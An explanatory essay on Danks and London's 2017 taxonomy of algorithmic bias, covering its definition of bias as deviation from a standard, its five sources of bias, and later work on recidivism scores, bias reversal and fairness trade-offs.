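# Danks and London's "Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems" (2017): its taxonomy, argument and reception

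## The paper and its definition of bias

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017), by David Danks and Alex John London, philosophers then at Carnegie Mellon University, is about what people mean when they call a computer system biased. Danks and London argue that "algorithmic bias" refers to several different things, which enter a system at different points and need different responses, and that some of them do no harm. They argue from definitions and short examples, most of them imaginary, and present no experiments or theorems. The paper appeared in a special track on AI and autonomy in the proceedings of the Twenty-Sixth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), pages 4691 to 4697.

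The paper's examples lean towards cars and weapons, and it gives only a paragraph to distinctions that could fill a chapter, partly because of the track it was written for. IJCAI had made autonomy the theme of that year's conference, and its call for papers cited self-driving cars, drones and personal assistants as products that had turned abstract questions into everyday ones. The call invited philosophical, legal and social papers as well as technical ones, and limited them to six pages of text plus one of references.

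Danks and London were responding to public complaints of bias in Google searches, Facebook feeds and the photo app FaceApp, and to a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica of the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces such worries back to Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped to computerise the Bank of America in the 1950s and came to think that such systems let large institutions reinforce their existing hierarchies. Danks and London were bothered that some people used "bias" as a plain description and others as an accusation, often about the same piece of software. A statistician who calls an estimate biased is reporting where it falls relative to the true value, while someone who reads in a newspaper that a court's software is biased understands that the court is wronging people, so the two could agree on every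 fact about the software and still quarrel. Danks and London conclude that the term has "little coherent content" in public discussion, and they see no reason to expect a single remedy for everything called bias.

### Basic terms, and why autonomous systems

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for turning inputs into outputs. In older software a programmer writes the whole procedure, but in machine learning the programmer writes a learning algorithm that searches a set of examples (the training data) for patterns and produces a second procedure, the model, for use on new cases. In a later survey, *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) describe this as a learning algorithm L applied to a dataset D to yield a model M. Their running example is a university that runs a learning algorithm on the records of past students to get a model that predicts how likely a new student is to succeed.

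Arguments about algorithmic bias, they add, are nearly always about M. The 2017 paper uses "algorithm" for both L and M, so the reader has to work out which is meant. A learning algorithm with no slant of its own can still produce a slanted model if the examples are slanted.

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on its own conclusions without a person approving each step. A self-driving car is the standard example. Danks contributed to *Algorithmic Bias and the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2018 primer for diplomats published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which compares the algorithms in such a machine to its brain. Danks and London are interested in the algorithms for learning, recognising the context and adapting to it, whether these run during the system's development or its use.

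Danks and London concentrate on autonomous systems because there may be nobody in a position to catch a mistake. A loan officer who reads a score before deciding can notice that the scores look wrong for some kind of applicant and discount them, but an autonomous system may have no such person. Adding a human monitor may not be enough either, because complicated systems are hard to understand and some kinds of bias lie in how a system reached a decision. A monitor who sees only the decisions can count how many went against women, but can't tell from that count whether the system used an applicant's sex to reach them. Danks and London fear that people will assume the machine is impartial while it does harm that nobody notices in time.

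That is a good reason to worry more about autonomous systems, but it plays no part in the definition of bias, which would apply equally to a paper questionnaire. Danks and London say that harmful bias also arises outside autonomous systems, and their most prominent real case, the reoffending scores, does not involve one.

### Bias as deviation from a standard

Danks and London write that bias "simply refers to deviation from a standard". They call this an older and more neutral sense of the word than the everyday one, in which bias is a fault by definition. In this sense, finding a bias does not settle whether the deviation is bad. Several later writers reject the neutral sense.

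It follows that "biased" is incomplete on its own, in the way that "to the left" is incomplete until someone says to the left of what. The kinds of bias correspond to the kinds of standard:

- **Statistical bias** is deviation from a statistical standard, such as the true rate of something in a population.
- **Moral bias** is deviation of a judgment or outcome from a moral norm.
- **Legal bias** is deviation from what the law requires or permits. A lender's model has a legal bias if it uses a variable that the law forbids lenders to use.

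Danks and London mention social and psychological bias as well, and leave the list open.

The statistical case needs one refinement. Taken literally, the 2017 wording makes any estimate that misses the true value a biased one, and that is looser than what statisticians mean. Suppose that 51.7% of a population are women, and a pollster draws 1,000 people at random and finds 50%. The estimate is off by 1.7 points, but only by luck: over many such polls the misses would cancel. Statisticians call an estimator (a rule for getting an estimate from a sample) biased when they do not cancel:

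bias = (average estimate over repeated samples) − (true value)

A pollster who sampled only engineering firms would repeatedly get estimates that were too low, which is bias in the statistician's sense. Fazelpour and Danks add this missing condition by defining bias as *systematic* deviation from a norm or standard in an algorithm's output, performance or impact.

One system can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another, as their university example shows if we add some invented numbers. Suppose the university's records show that 80% of students from group A and 65% of students from group B graduated, and that part of the difference came from unfair treatment of group B. A model trained on these records predicts the same rates for new students. It has no statistical bias relative to the records, but it has a moral bias relative to a norm that the university should not hold past mistreatment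 against its next students. If the law also bars the university from using group membership in admissions, and the university admits students by these predictions, there is a legal bias too. If a second university, where 75% of both groups graduate, installs the same model, the predictions will be wrong for both groups, so the model will have a statistical bias there even though its code is unchanged. Fazelpour and Danks conclude more generally that bias depends on where and for what purpose people use an algorithm, as well as on its mathematics.

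Naming the kind of standard, such as "statistical", may still not specify which standard is meant. In 2017 Danks and London used the true population value as an example of a statistical standard. In 2021 Fazelpour and Danks illustrated statistical bias with predictions that differ from the training data. A model that accurately reproduces an unrepresentative sample is biased by the first standard but not by the second.

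Moral standards are harder still, because people disagree about them. Fazelpour and Danks observe that members of a university will put different weights on keeping students enrolled, helping those who were unlikely to succeed, and making up for past inequities. A model that suits one set of priorities will look biased to people with another. The UNIDIR primer describes moral bias as deviation from "established" moral norms, which is easier to apply but gives no guidance where no norm is established.

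### Women in two professions

Danks and London take their example from the American labour market, where women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, who treat speech and swallowing disorders. Both figures match the 2016 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, though it gives the second as 97.5%. The table lists 130,000 aerospace engineers and 162,000 speech-language pathologists.

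Danks and London say that both professions show a statistical bias "relative to the overall population", but they do not give the population figure. According to the Bureau's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, about 253.5 million civilians aged 16 and over lived outside institutions in 2016. Of these, 122.5 million were men, so women were 51.7%. The result depends on the standard chosen. The table shows how far each profession's share of women was above or below three possible standards, in percentage points.

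| Standard (2016) | Share of women in the standard | Aerospace engineers | Speech-language pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population aged 16 and over | 51.7% | −43.9 | +45.8 |
| All employed people | 46.8% | −39.0 | +50.7 |
| The profession's wider occupational group | 14.2% (architecture and engineering); 75.6% (healthcare practitioners and technical) | −6.4 | +21.9 |

Compared with the whole population, the two professions deviate by about the same amount in opposite directions. Compared with other architects and engineers, aerospace engineers look only a little unusual. None of these standards is correct in general. The last row is the right comparison for asking whether aerospace has a problem that the rest of engineering lacks, but it can't show what keeps women out of engineering altogether. Some occupations meet one standard but not another. For example, women were 46.9% of medical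 scientists, which is almost exactly their share of all employed people but nearly five points below their share of the population.

The table does not show whether either profession ought to have the gender balance it does, which is a moral question. Danks and London note that people often use a measurable statistical bias as a proxy for a moral bias that is hard to observe directly. They accept that the shortage of women in aerospace engineering is a reason to look for hidden structures that work against women. But a moral judgment about the 7.8% figure also requires a moral standard, such as a view about which factors may properly influence a person's chances of getting a job, and facts that the percentage does not include, such as who applied and who was turned away.

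A hiring example in the UNIDIR primer shows how much can depend on those facts. An algorithm may seem to favour men when it actually favours people who meet some job requirement, which more men than women happen to meet. This contrast is slightly too simple, because by the neutral definition the algorithm is still biased relative to an equal hiring rate, whatever the cause. If the job does not need the requirement, the women it screens out also still have a complaint. The cause does, however, affect where an employer should look for the remedy.

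In a footnote, Danks and London suggest that the two professions may not be parallel cases. They write that there is a history of workplace discrimination against women but not against men, so a deviation that disadvantages women is more likely to reflect discrimination than one that disadvantages men. The table shows that the two gaps are nearly the same size when measured against the population, so any difference in how strongly they indicate discrimination has to come from what is known about the background. Danks and London do not turn this into a rule. They allow that something objectionable may be keeping men out of speech and language pathology, and finding out would again take a well-defined moral standard and more facts than the headcount.

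The footnote's reasoning is sound within limits, but it assumes that one can tell from the direction of a gap whom it disadvantages, and this is not always obvious. If women went into speech and language pathology in large numbers partly because other professions were closed to them, then the 97% figure also reflects discrimination against women.

### What a charge of bias has to name

Danks and London conclude that a "bare accusation" of algorithmic bias is uninformative because it leaves out which norm the algorithm deviates from, how far it deviates, the source of the deviation, and whether the deviation is objectionable all things considered. "Uninformative" is a little strong, since listeners usually guess a norm from the context, but different listeners guess different norms.

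A complete charge against the university's model might be that its predictions for part-time students are eight points below their actual graduation rates, because nearly all the records in the training data came from full-time students. The university can check that claim and respond by collecting more records. More records would not help if the charge were that the model uses a variable the law forbids. This is why Danks and London want a charge to include the source of the bias as well as the standard, and why most of their taxonomy is a list of five sources.

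Danks and London are equally wary of loose claims of neutrality and objectivity. A company that advertises its system as unbiased has also not said what standard it is using to judge bias, and a buyer has the same reason to ask.

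## The five sources of bias

Danks and London sort biases by how they enter a system. A bias can enter through the data, the choice of which information to use, or the way the algorithm processes that information. It can also enter when people use an otherwise sound system in a context it doesn't suit, or misinterpret its output. A bias from any of these sources can be statistical, moral or legal. Danks and London believe their list covers the great majority of cases but don't claim it is complete.

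### Training data bias

Training data bias enters when the examples a system learns from deviate from the standard set by its intended use. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car intended for the whole United States but trained mostly in one city, such as Pittsburgh, where Uber had its cars. The car would learn local customs as if they were national ones. They don't name a custom, but a well-known one is the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic as soon as the light changes. A car trained to predict this everywhere would wrongly predict what drivers in Chicago do.

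In this example, the learning algorithm may be faultless and the data may describe Pittsburgh perfectly. The car is statistically biased relative to traffic in the country as a whole, though not relative to traffic in Pittsburgh. The national standard is the relevant one because the makers intend to sell the car across the country. The standard can also be moral, as with the university whose records reflected unfair treatment of one group.

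This kind of bias is easy to miss. Developers seldom publish their training data, and according to the UNIDIR primer, the system will work well in the narrow setting it learned from, so the fault shows only when people use it more widely. Even a difference in soil between the training setting and the new one may confuse an autonomous weapon's sensors.

### When biased data reverse the bias

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) used an economic model and found that prejudice in training data can make an algorithm *more* favourable to the group that suffered from it. This is an exception to "bias in, bias out", the slogan critics of algorithms often use to sum up the danger of training data.

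Their main example is a police force that searches pedestrians for contraband. Let Y be 1 if a pedestrian is carrying some and 0 if not. The officer sees features that go into the records (X), such as age and location, and others that do not (U), such as how nervous the person looks. R is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones. The officer searches when

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

The left side is the probability of contraband given everything the officer sees, c is the cost of a search relative to the value of a find, and τ is the officer's prejudice. A prejudiced officer needs less suspicion to search a Black pedestrian. A data scientist then trains a model to predict contraband, using data only on the people the police searched, because nobody knows what the others were carrying.

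Suppose that half of the pedestrians of each race look nervous and half look calm, and that 30% of the nervous ones and 10% of the calm ones carry contraband. The true rate is then 20% for both races. Officers search white pedestrians whose chance of carrying contraband is at least 20%, so they search only the nervous ones and record a rate of 30%. They search Black pedestrians whose chance is at least 5%, so they search everyone and record a rate of 20%. The model has no data on nervousness, so it rates white pedestrians as the greater risk. If the officers had been unprejudiced and used the 20% threshold for everyone, the model would have predicted 30% for both races.

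Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and it also occurs where prejudice leads to fewer records. If a prejudiced manager hires only outstanding Black applicants, a model trained on the performance of past employees overestimates later Black applicants. Prejudice makes the predictions more favourable to Black people in both examples, but more accurate only in the police example and less accurate in the hiring one.

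The result needs all of the following to hold:

- The developer learns the outcome only for people whom the decision-maker selected.
- The decision-maker is prejudiced in the sense of applying a different threshold to one group.
- The decision-maker acts on informative features that the data leave out.
- The records state the outcome correctly. Officers who plant evidence on Black pedestrians, or overlook it on white ones, break this assumption.
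- The model uses race, or other inputs that reveal it. Otherwise the effect can go either way.

The developer's choice of what to predict matters as much. A model that predicts whether an officer would *search* someone inherits the officers' prejudice, and so does a model whose developer counts everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring software commonly train it on past human decisions, so this kind of inheritance is not rare. They also ran a simulation on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, deleting some searches to create data sets with different degrees of prejudice. As prejudice increased, models that predicted contraband put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models that predicted searches put more there. Because the prejudice in these data sets was artificial, the simulation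 shows that the mechanism works on realistic data but not that it operated in New York.

Employers also cannot be relied on to choose the reversing model. Jin (2022), in *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, compared what a firm would earn from the reversing and inheriting models when hiring from a disadvantaged group. The reversing model earns more if past decision-makers' prejudice was below a certain level, and the inheriting model earns more above it. In Jin's model, the firms with the most prejudiced data therefore have a commercial reason to perpetuate the prejudice.

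This is consistent with Danks and London, who claim only that biased data *can* produce a biased model. But "the data are biased" is an incomplete diagnosis, because prejudice in who gets recorded may have the opposite effect to prejudice in what is recorded about them.

### Algorithmic focus bias

Even a representative set of records can contain information that a system ought not to use. Algorithmic focus bias comes from using such information or from leaving out relevant information. The UNIDIR primer gives the deliberately silly example of deciding whether to release prisoners by whether they like jam on their toast.

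The more serious example is legally protected information. Suppose the law forbids lenders to use race, and in a lender's records 10% of one racial group and 20% of another failed to repay. A model that uses race can match both rates, but it has a legal bias. If the groups are equal in size and alike in every other recorded respect, a model without race will predict 15% for everyone, which is too high for one group and too low for the other. Danks and London describe this as a forced choice between a legal bias and a statistical one. The statistical bias exists only relative to each group's rate, since 15% is correct for all applicants together. The UNIDIR primer adds that developers often have no real choice, because they have to obey the law.

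Deleting race from the data may not prevent focus bias. The primer describes two schoolteachers with the same salary and credit score applying for the same loan. If they live in different neighbourhoods and address is correlated with race, the model may treat them very differently. Whether this is a focus bias depends on the norm. A law that only forbids using certain variables, such as race, permits the use of address, but a moral norm against unjustly harming a racial group may not.

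### Algorithmic processing bias

Algorithmic processing bias comes from how the algorithm itself transforms its data. The clearest example is a statistically biased estimator. Suppose a hospital has treated three patients for a rare disease and all three recovered. The raw estimate of the recovery rate is 100%, but three patients are too few to support that conclusion. A smoothed estimate might add one imaginary recovery and one imaginary death, giving four recoveries out of five, or 80%. If the true rate is 90%, this method gives an average estimate of 74% across many samples of three patients, a bias of −16 points. Developers accept biases like this to make estimates less sensitive to small or unusual samples.

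The other example is an autonomous weapon with an ethical module, an idea Danks and London take from the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues. The module stops the weapon from firing at enemy combatants near a UNESCO-protected historical site. Danks and London call this a statistical bias because the weapon's decisions deviate from those a neutral algorithm might have made. This stretches the term, because the weapon may have estimated everything correctly, including that the target is an enemy, and the module changes only what the weapon does next. It would be clearer to say that the weapon deviates from the standard of military success to meet a moral one.

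Danks and London think that many processing biases, and perhaps most, are deliberate in this way. They don't count cases, and in all their examples the designers introduced the bias knowingly. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson 2022) collects cases in which nobody intended the bias. Stinson, a philosopher, was answering AI researchers such as Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who had blamed biased data. Stinson distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it, and argues that it can be located in the algorithm even if nobody wanted the result.

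The main example is collaborative filtering, a method that recommends to each user what similar users liked. It does not recommend new books, because they have no ratings, and it recommends popular books too often, which brings them still more ratings. Stinson calls both effects unintended side-effects of the design. If they lead a service to under-recommend works by and for minorities, those works could sell badly and their authors could struggle to fund the next ones. Stinson's earlier paper on this method, *Algorithms are not neutral* (2021), disputes the impression that clean data and good intentions would be enough to prevent bias.

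Experiments support attributing part of the problem to the algorithm. *Hidden Author Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) compared collaborative filtering algorithms on the same data. All but three increased the share of American authors, and those that did also recommended too many popular books. *Crank up the volume* (2019) found that different algorithms passed on the preferences in a set of film ratings quite differently. Since the data were the same each time, they can't explain the differences between the algorithms. But the data are still partly responsible for the bias, because they contain the slant that an algorithm then passes on or enlarges.

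Stinson gives a clearer example without machine learning. School boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order but could not hire teachers fast enough, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks. The surname data were accurate, and the bias came from the alphabetical ordering.

Danks and London's category of processing bias covers everything Stinson describes, and their "perhaps most" allows for exceptions, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. But the examples in the 2017 paper make processing bias look more benign than it is. A designer can choose an algorithm deliberately without choosing its bias. Stinson traces several of the harms to the common decision to maximise average accuracy, which favours whatever works for the majority. Designers usually make that decision without considering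 the people it will serve badly.

### Transfer context bias

Transfer context bias arises when people use a system outside the contexts its makers intended. The system may work well in those contexts but is biased if it departs from what good performance requires in the new one. An American self-driving car would be dangerous in Britain, where people drive on the left, but everyone would notice the problem. Danks and London also give a subtler example, a healthcare system moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic. The patients are different, so its predictions will probably have a statistical bias. If it is also built for the hospital's level of resources, it may allocate care wrongly at the clinic, which is a moral bias.

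Danks and London admit that transfer context bias differs only slightly from training data bias. If the car's makers had intended it for the whole world, its failure in Britain would count as training data bias, even though the car, the data and the accident would be the same. The distinction depends only on the intended use, which makers often don't state.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the Ohio Risk Assessment System, a pretrial tool developed from a sample of 452 defendants in Ohio and now used by courts across the United States. Its use in other states is an example of transfer context bias if its builders meant it only for Ohio, and of training data bias if they meant it for the whole country. The distinction matters because it affects who should act. A developer with unrepresentative data should collect more, while a court that has borrowed another state's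 tool should test it locally or stop using it. But the distinction also gives developers an incentive to declare a narrow purpose once something has gone wrong.

### Interpretation bias

Interpretation bias occurs when the user, or another part of the system, takes an output to mean something it does not. It can arise even in the intended context. Danks and London first give the example of regression, which predicts an outcome from a sum of inputs, each weighted by a coefficient. People often read a coefficient as the strength of that input's causal influence, but an input can have a large coefficient because it is an *effect* of the outcome. For example, the number of open umbrellas helps to predict whether it is raining, but umbrellas do not cause rain. The prediction may be accurate even though the reader's conclusion is biased, in that it deviates from the actual causal structure.

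Their other example is a monitoring system that chooses whom to watch using a score called "surveillance value". The score could mean how uncertain the system is about someone's identity, how likely the person is to be doing something that merits surveillance, or how closely the person resembles known bad actors in a database. The UNIDIR primer describes a possible mistake in which the system treats uncertainty about someone's identity as the probability that the person is a terrorist. It would then monitor people whose papers are in poor order.

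Danks and London partly accept that taking a car to the wrong country (transfer context bias) or misreading a score (interpretation bias) is the user's mistake and not a bias of the algorithm. They still list transfer context bias because they think many cases called algorithmic bias are really misuse. They include interpretation bias because, they say, developers can rarely specify exactly what an output means in every context, so the user may have had no way to know. The "user" may also be another program.

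The UNIDIR primer places more of the blame on the user. Its example is a weapon that fires on any ship that crosses a boundary, used by a commander who believes it distinguishes friends from enemies. The weapon fires on friendly ships inside the line and spares hostile ones just outside. The primer classes this as the commander's failure, which seems right if the manual was clear but much less so if it was not.

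### Recidivism scores

The scores that American courts use to predict reoffending show how several sources can combine. The UNIDIR primer works out two of them.

The first source is the training data. The algorithms learned from facts such as a person's past dealings with the police and whether the police later arrested that person again. Police watch some groups more closely than others, so those groups appear more often in the records, and the algorithms learn patterns of policing as well as crime. Bias reversal gives no reassurance here, because it assumes that the records are correct about the outcome, when an arrest depends partly on what the police do.

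The direction of this bias is less predictable than the primer implies. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite ample evidence that American minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. But among violent crimes known to the police in 16 states, they found that arrests were *more* common when the offender was White (36% against 19% for robbery, and 62% against 44% for aggravated assault). Much of the gap came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 89% of the offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In Nashville, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each city, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Anyone who claims that arrest data are biased therefore needs to specify which crimes and places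 they mean.

The other source of bias in the primer is interpretation. Users took the scores to be the probability that someone would commit another crime, when they were predictions of arrest, so they did not correct for what they knew about policing. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Northpointe, the maker of the COMPAS score, had defined recidivism in a 2009 study as an arrest serious enough for fingerprinting. In its guide for practitioners, however, Northpointe said that the score was meant to predict a new "offense". It is hard to call the misreading simple user error, because a judge who read the guide would have had good reason to think that the score was about crime.

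ProPublica also had to use police and court records. It found that, among defendants with no new recorded offence within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Some of these people may have committed crimes that the police never discovered, so the comparison shows a bias relative to recorded reoffending but not how large the gap would be relative to actual reoffending.

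Later work adds focus and processing bias to the primer's diagnosis. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, consider two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again. But it takes fewer crimes to build up the same record under heavy policing, so if neighbourhood has little effect on crime, the same person is probably *less* likely to offend. Adding neighbourhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrest and worsens its predictions of crime. This is guaranteed in a linear model when, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the added variable is correlated with arrest in one direction and with crime in the other. Developers have to make an assumption about the correlation with crime, because they have no full record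 of crime to check it against.

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used causal methods to separate the racial bias in the COMPAS data from the bias the model adds in processing it. They found that regression models of this type amplify the bias already in the data. If they are right, better records would reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

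Courts and prisons in Britain and elsewhere still use predictions of rearrest. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes how evaluators often call such tools objective because people with the same age, gender and arrest record get the same score. That test uses the arrest record as the standard, so it cannot detect bias in who gets arrested.

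## Why some statistical bias can be acceptable or needed

Danks and London conclude that some statistical bias is harmless and that some is worth creating deliberately. They give several reasons, most in only a few sentences, and some are stronger than others.

### Reducing total error

The least controversial reason comes from statistics. The usual measure of an estimator's total error is its mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between the estimate and the true value. It has two parts:

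mean squared error = bias² + variance

Variance is how much an estimate changes from one sample to the next. A little more bias can be worthwhile if it reduces variance by a larger amount. Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off.

Suppose the true value of some average is 1, and the sample mean is an unbiased estimate of it with a variance of 1. The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is then 1. If we halve every estimate, they average 0.5, so the bias is −0.5 and its square is 0.25. Halving also divides the variance by four, to 0.25, so the mean squared error falls to 0.5. But if the true value is 3, halving gives a bias of −1.5, and the mean squared error rises to 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Halving reduces the error only if the true value lies between about −1.7 and 1.7, and we don't know the true value when we estimate it.

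The hospital that smoothed its recovery rate by adding an imaginary recovery and an imaginary death has the same difficulty. With three patients and a true rate of 70%, smoothing cuts the mean squared error from 0.070 to 0.032. With a true rate of 90%, it raises the error from 0.030 to 0.036. Smoothing reduces the error for any true rate between about 12% and 88%, so it suits a doctor who knows nothing about the disease but not one who knows that nearly everyone recovers. The UNIDIR primer makes a similar point about weapons. Developers with little data have to assume how common each kind of target is, and if they assume wrongly, the weapon may be badly biased even though they did everything else correctly.

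Danks and London cite a 1992 paper on neural networks by Stuart Geman and colleagues for the trade-off between bias and variance. In the textbook account, a more flexible model has less bias and more variance, so the best model is of medium size. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that a model's error on new cases falls and then rises as the model grows, but can fall again once the model is large enough to fit its training data exactly. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) measured bias and variance separately in image-recognition networks and traced this pattern to variance, which rises and then falls as the network gets bigger. The formula still holds, but a developer can sometimes lower variance by using a larger model without accepting more bias, so the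 trade is less often necessary than it seemed in 2017.

A lower total error may also mask larger errors for some groups. A model that pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average changes the estimate most for groups with few records. If a small group is unusual, its estimate may get worse while the average error falls.

### Offsetting one bias with another

Developers sometimes know what bias their data contains but can't remove it. Danks and London suggest that they can then add an opposing bias to the processing, so that the system as a whole is unbiased even though its parts are not.

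For example, if a population is half urban and half rural, and 10% of urban people and 30% of rural people have an illness, the true rate is 20%. In a sample that is 80% urban, the rate would be 14%. Developers can correct this by giving each urban person a weight of 0.625 (50/80) and each rural person a weight of 2.5 (50/20), which brings the estimate back to 20%.

The developers must know the true mix for this to work. If they believe that 60% of the population is urban, their weights will give 18%. The rural people in the sample must also resemble those outside it. If the survey reached only rural people who live near towns, and their rate is 20%, even the correct weights will give 15%. According to the UNIDIR primer, developers rarely know the full extent of such a mismatch, so they usually can't compensate for it completely.

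Weighting accepts more variance to reduce bias, the reverse of smoothing. In a sample of 1,000, the 200 rural people now determine half the result, so the estimate depends more on which rural people were sampled. It is only about as precise as an estimate from 550 people picked at random from the whole population.

The person using an algorithm's output can also compensate for its bias. If an algorithm relies on information it ought not to use and this can't be prevented, Danks and London suggest that the user might refuse to act on its output alone. This is much less precise than a weight of 2.5. A user who knows that a score is unfair but not by how much may correct it too little, too much or in the wrong direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes research by Alex Albright on judges in Kentucky, who could depart from bail recommendations based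 on risk scores. They were more likely to impose cash bail against the recommendation when the defendant was Black. Their discretion therefore added a bias, regardless of any errors in the scores.

The UNIDIR primer gives the example of a college that adds a bonus to the exam scores of applicants from poor families because they had less help preparing. The primer calls the bonus a statistical bias that offsets a moral one. But if the exam understates these applicants' ability, a bonus of the right size makes the scores a more accurate measure of it.

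### Departing from the present on moral grounds

Accuracy can be a problem when the facts are unjust. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that helps allocate healthcare. Its decisions will affect the future population, so a model that accurately learns today's distribution may help perpetuate it. Developers might therefore train the model on data that show the distribution they want. The model would then avoid a moral bias because it was statistically biased relative to the present population.

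Whether the argument works depends on which data the developers change, which Danks and London do not specify. Suppose two districts are equally ill but the richer one received 70% of past spending. Training the model on an even split is a reasonable correction. But suppose 15% of people in the poorer district have diabetes, compared with 10% in the richer one, and the gap is a result of injustice. If a developer replaces the 15% with the 10% that ought to be true, the model will underestimate the poorer district's need and the district will receive less care. The argument therefore works for records of past decisions, but it can backfire with facts that the next decision depends on.

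The argument's moral premise has independent support. Deborah Hellman, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, argues that a bank can compound an old injustice by acting on accurate data about its victims. Black Americans have less wealth on average, partly because of past discrimination, so a lending model may score them lower even without any information about race. Hellman considers compounding the injustice a reason not to use the data this way, though other reasons can outweigh it. The entry also gives a non-algorithmic example of ignoring real differences in risk. Airports scan everyone's bags, although some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying something forbidden, and people generally see this as fair.

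In 2021 Fazelpour and Danks observed that the standard technical methods for making algorithms fairer work in much the same way as the healthcare proposal. Developers either alter the historical data to be closer to what they should have been, or add a fairness requirement to the learning algorithm. Both methods introduce a statistical bias to reduce a moral one, and may leave the cause of the moral bias untouched. For example, a university could adjust its predictions of which students will succeed without addressing the treatment that made some of them fail.

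Such a repair can be incomplete even in statistical terms. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates (the proportion of each group with the outcome). The groups then appeared to have reached parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from audit studies, which compare how employers treat matched applicants.

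### When standards conflict

A lender who may not use race, but whose records show different repayment rates for two racial groups, must choose between a legal bias and a statistical one. Danks and London argue that in such cases it is no longer clear what "unbiased" means, since the word suggests a goal that nobody can reach. That goes a little too far, because by their own definition "unbiased" still has a clear meaning once someone names the standard. The lender also faces this choice only because of the information it has. If the groups repay at different rates because their job security differs, a lender who records job security may be able to predict repayment well without using race.

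Danks and London also raise a harder case. Gender is normally irrelevant to judging how well someone does a job, so an algorithm that uses it has a moral bias. But suppose gender is correlated with a trait T that predicts performance but is hard to measure, and nobody would object to using T itself. They leave open whether an employer may then use gender as a proxy variable for T.

Here gender predicts the outcome only because it correlates with T, but that doesn't remove the objection to using it, since societies that forbid the use of gender usually forbid it even where it is informative. One could argue otherwise by symmetry. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a neutral variable becomes suspect as a proxy for gender if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with gender. By the same reasoning, perhaps gender becomes as innocent as T when it predicts the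 outcome only because it correlates with T.

It also matters who is harmed by the errors. If 60% of men and 40% of women have T, and an employer with few vacancies selects by gender alone, every job goes to a man. The women who have T lose their chance because the employer could not, or would not, measure it. Where T is merely expensive to measure, the employer saves money by using gender, and those women lose out. This seems a strong reason against using gender as a proxy in hiring. It might be a weaker reason where the decision gives people extra help and a mistake does them little harm.

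### The impossibility results

Standards can conflict even when nobody objects to any of the variables. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this for tools that label people as high or low risk. The proof uses a relation between these quantities:

- **The base rate**, p, is the share of a group who go on to reoffend.
- **Precision** is the share of those labelled high risk who reoffend.
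- **Detection** is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

In every group,

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and detection rate, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 people.

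| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (detection) | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 75 | 30 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

People labelled high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive the label as someone in group B who will not. Developers can equalise these false positive rates only by letting the groups differ in precision or in the share of reoffenders detected.

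This explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica objected to the higher false positive rate for Black defendants, and Northpointe replied that the score's precision was about the same for Black and white defendants. In the Florida data that both sides used, Chouldechova found recorded reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With equal precision and equal detection rates, that difference would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times as high. The actual ratio was nearly two, so the theorem guarantees a gap but does not account for all of the one observed.

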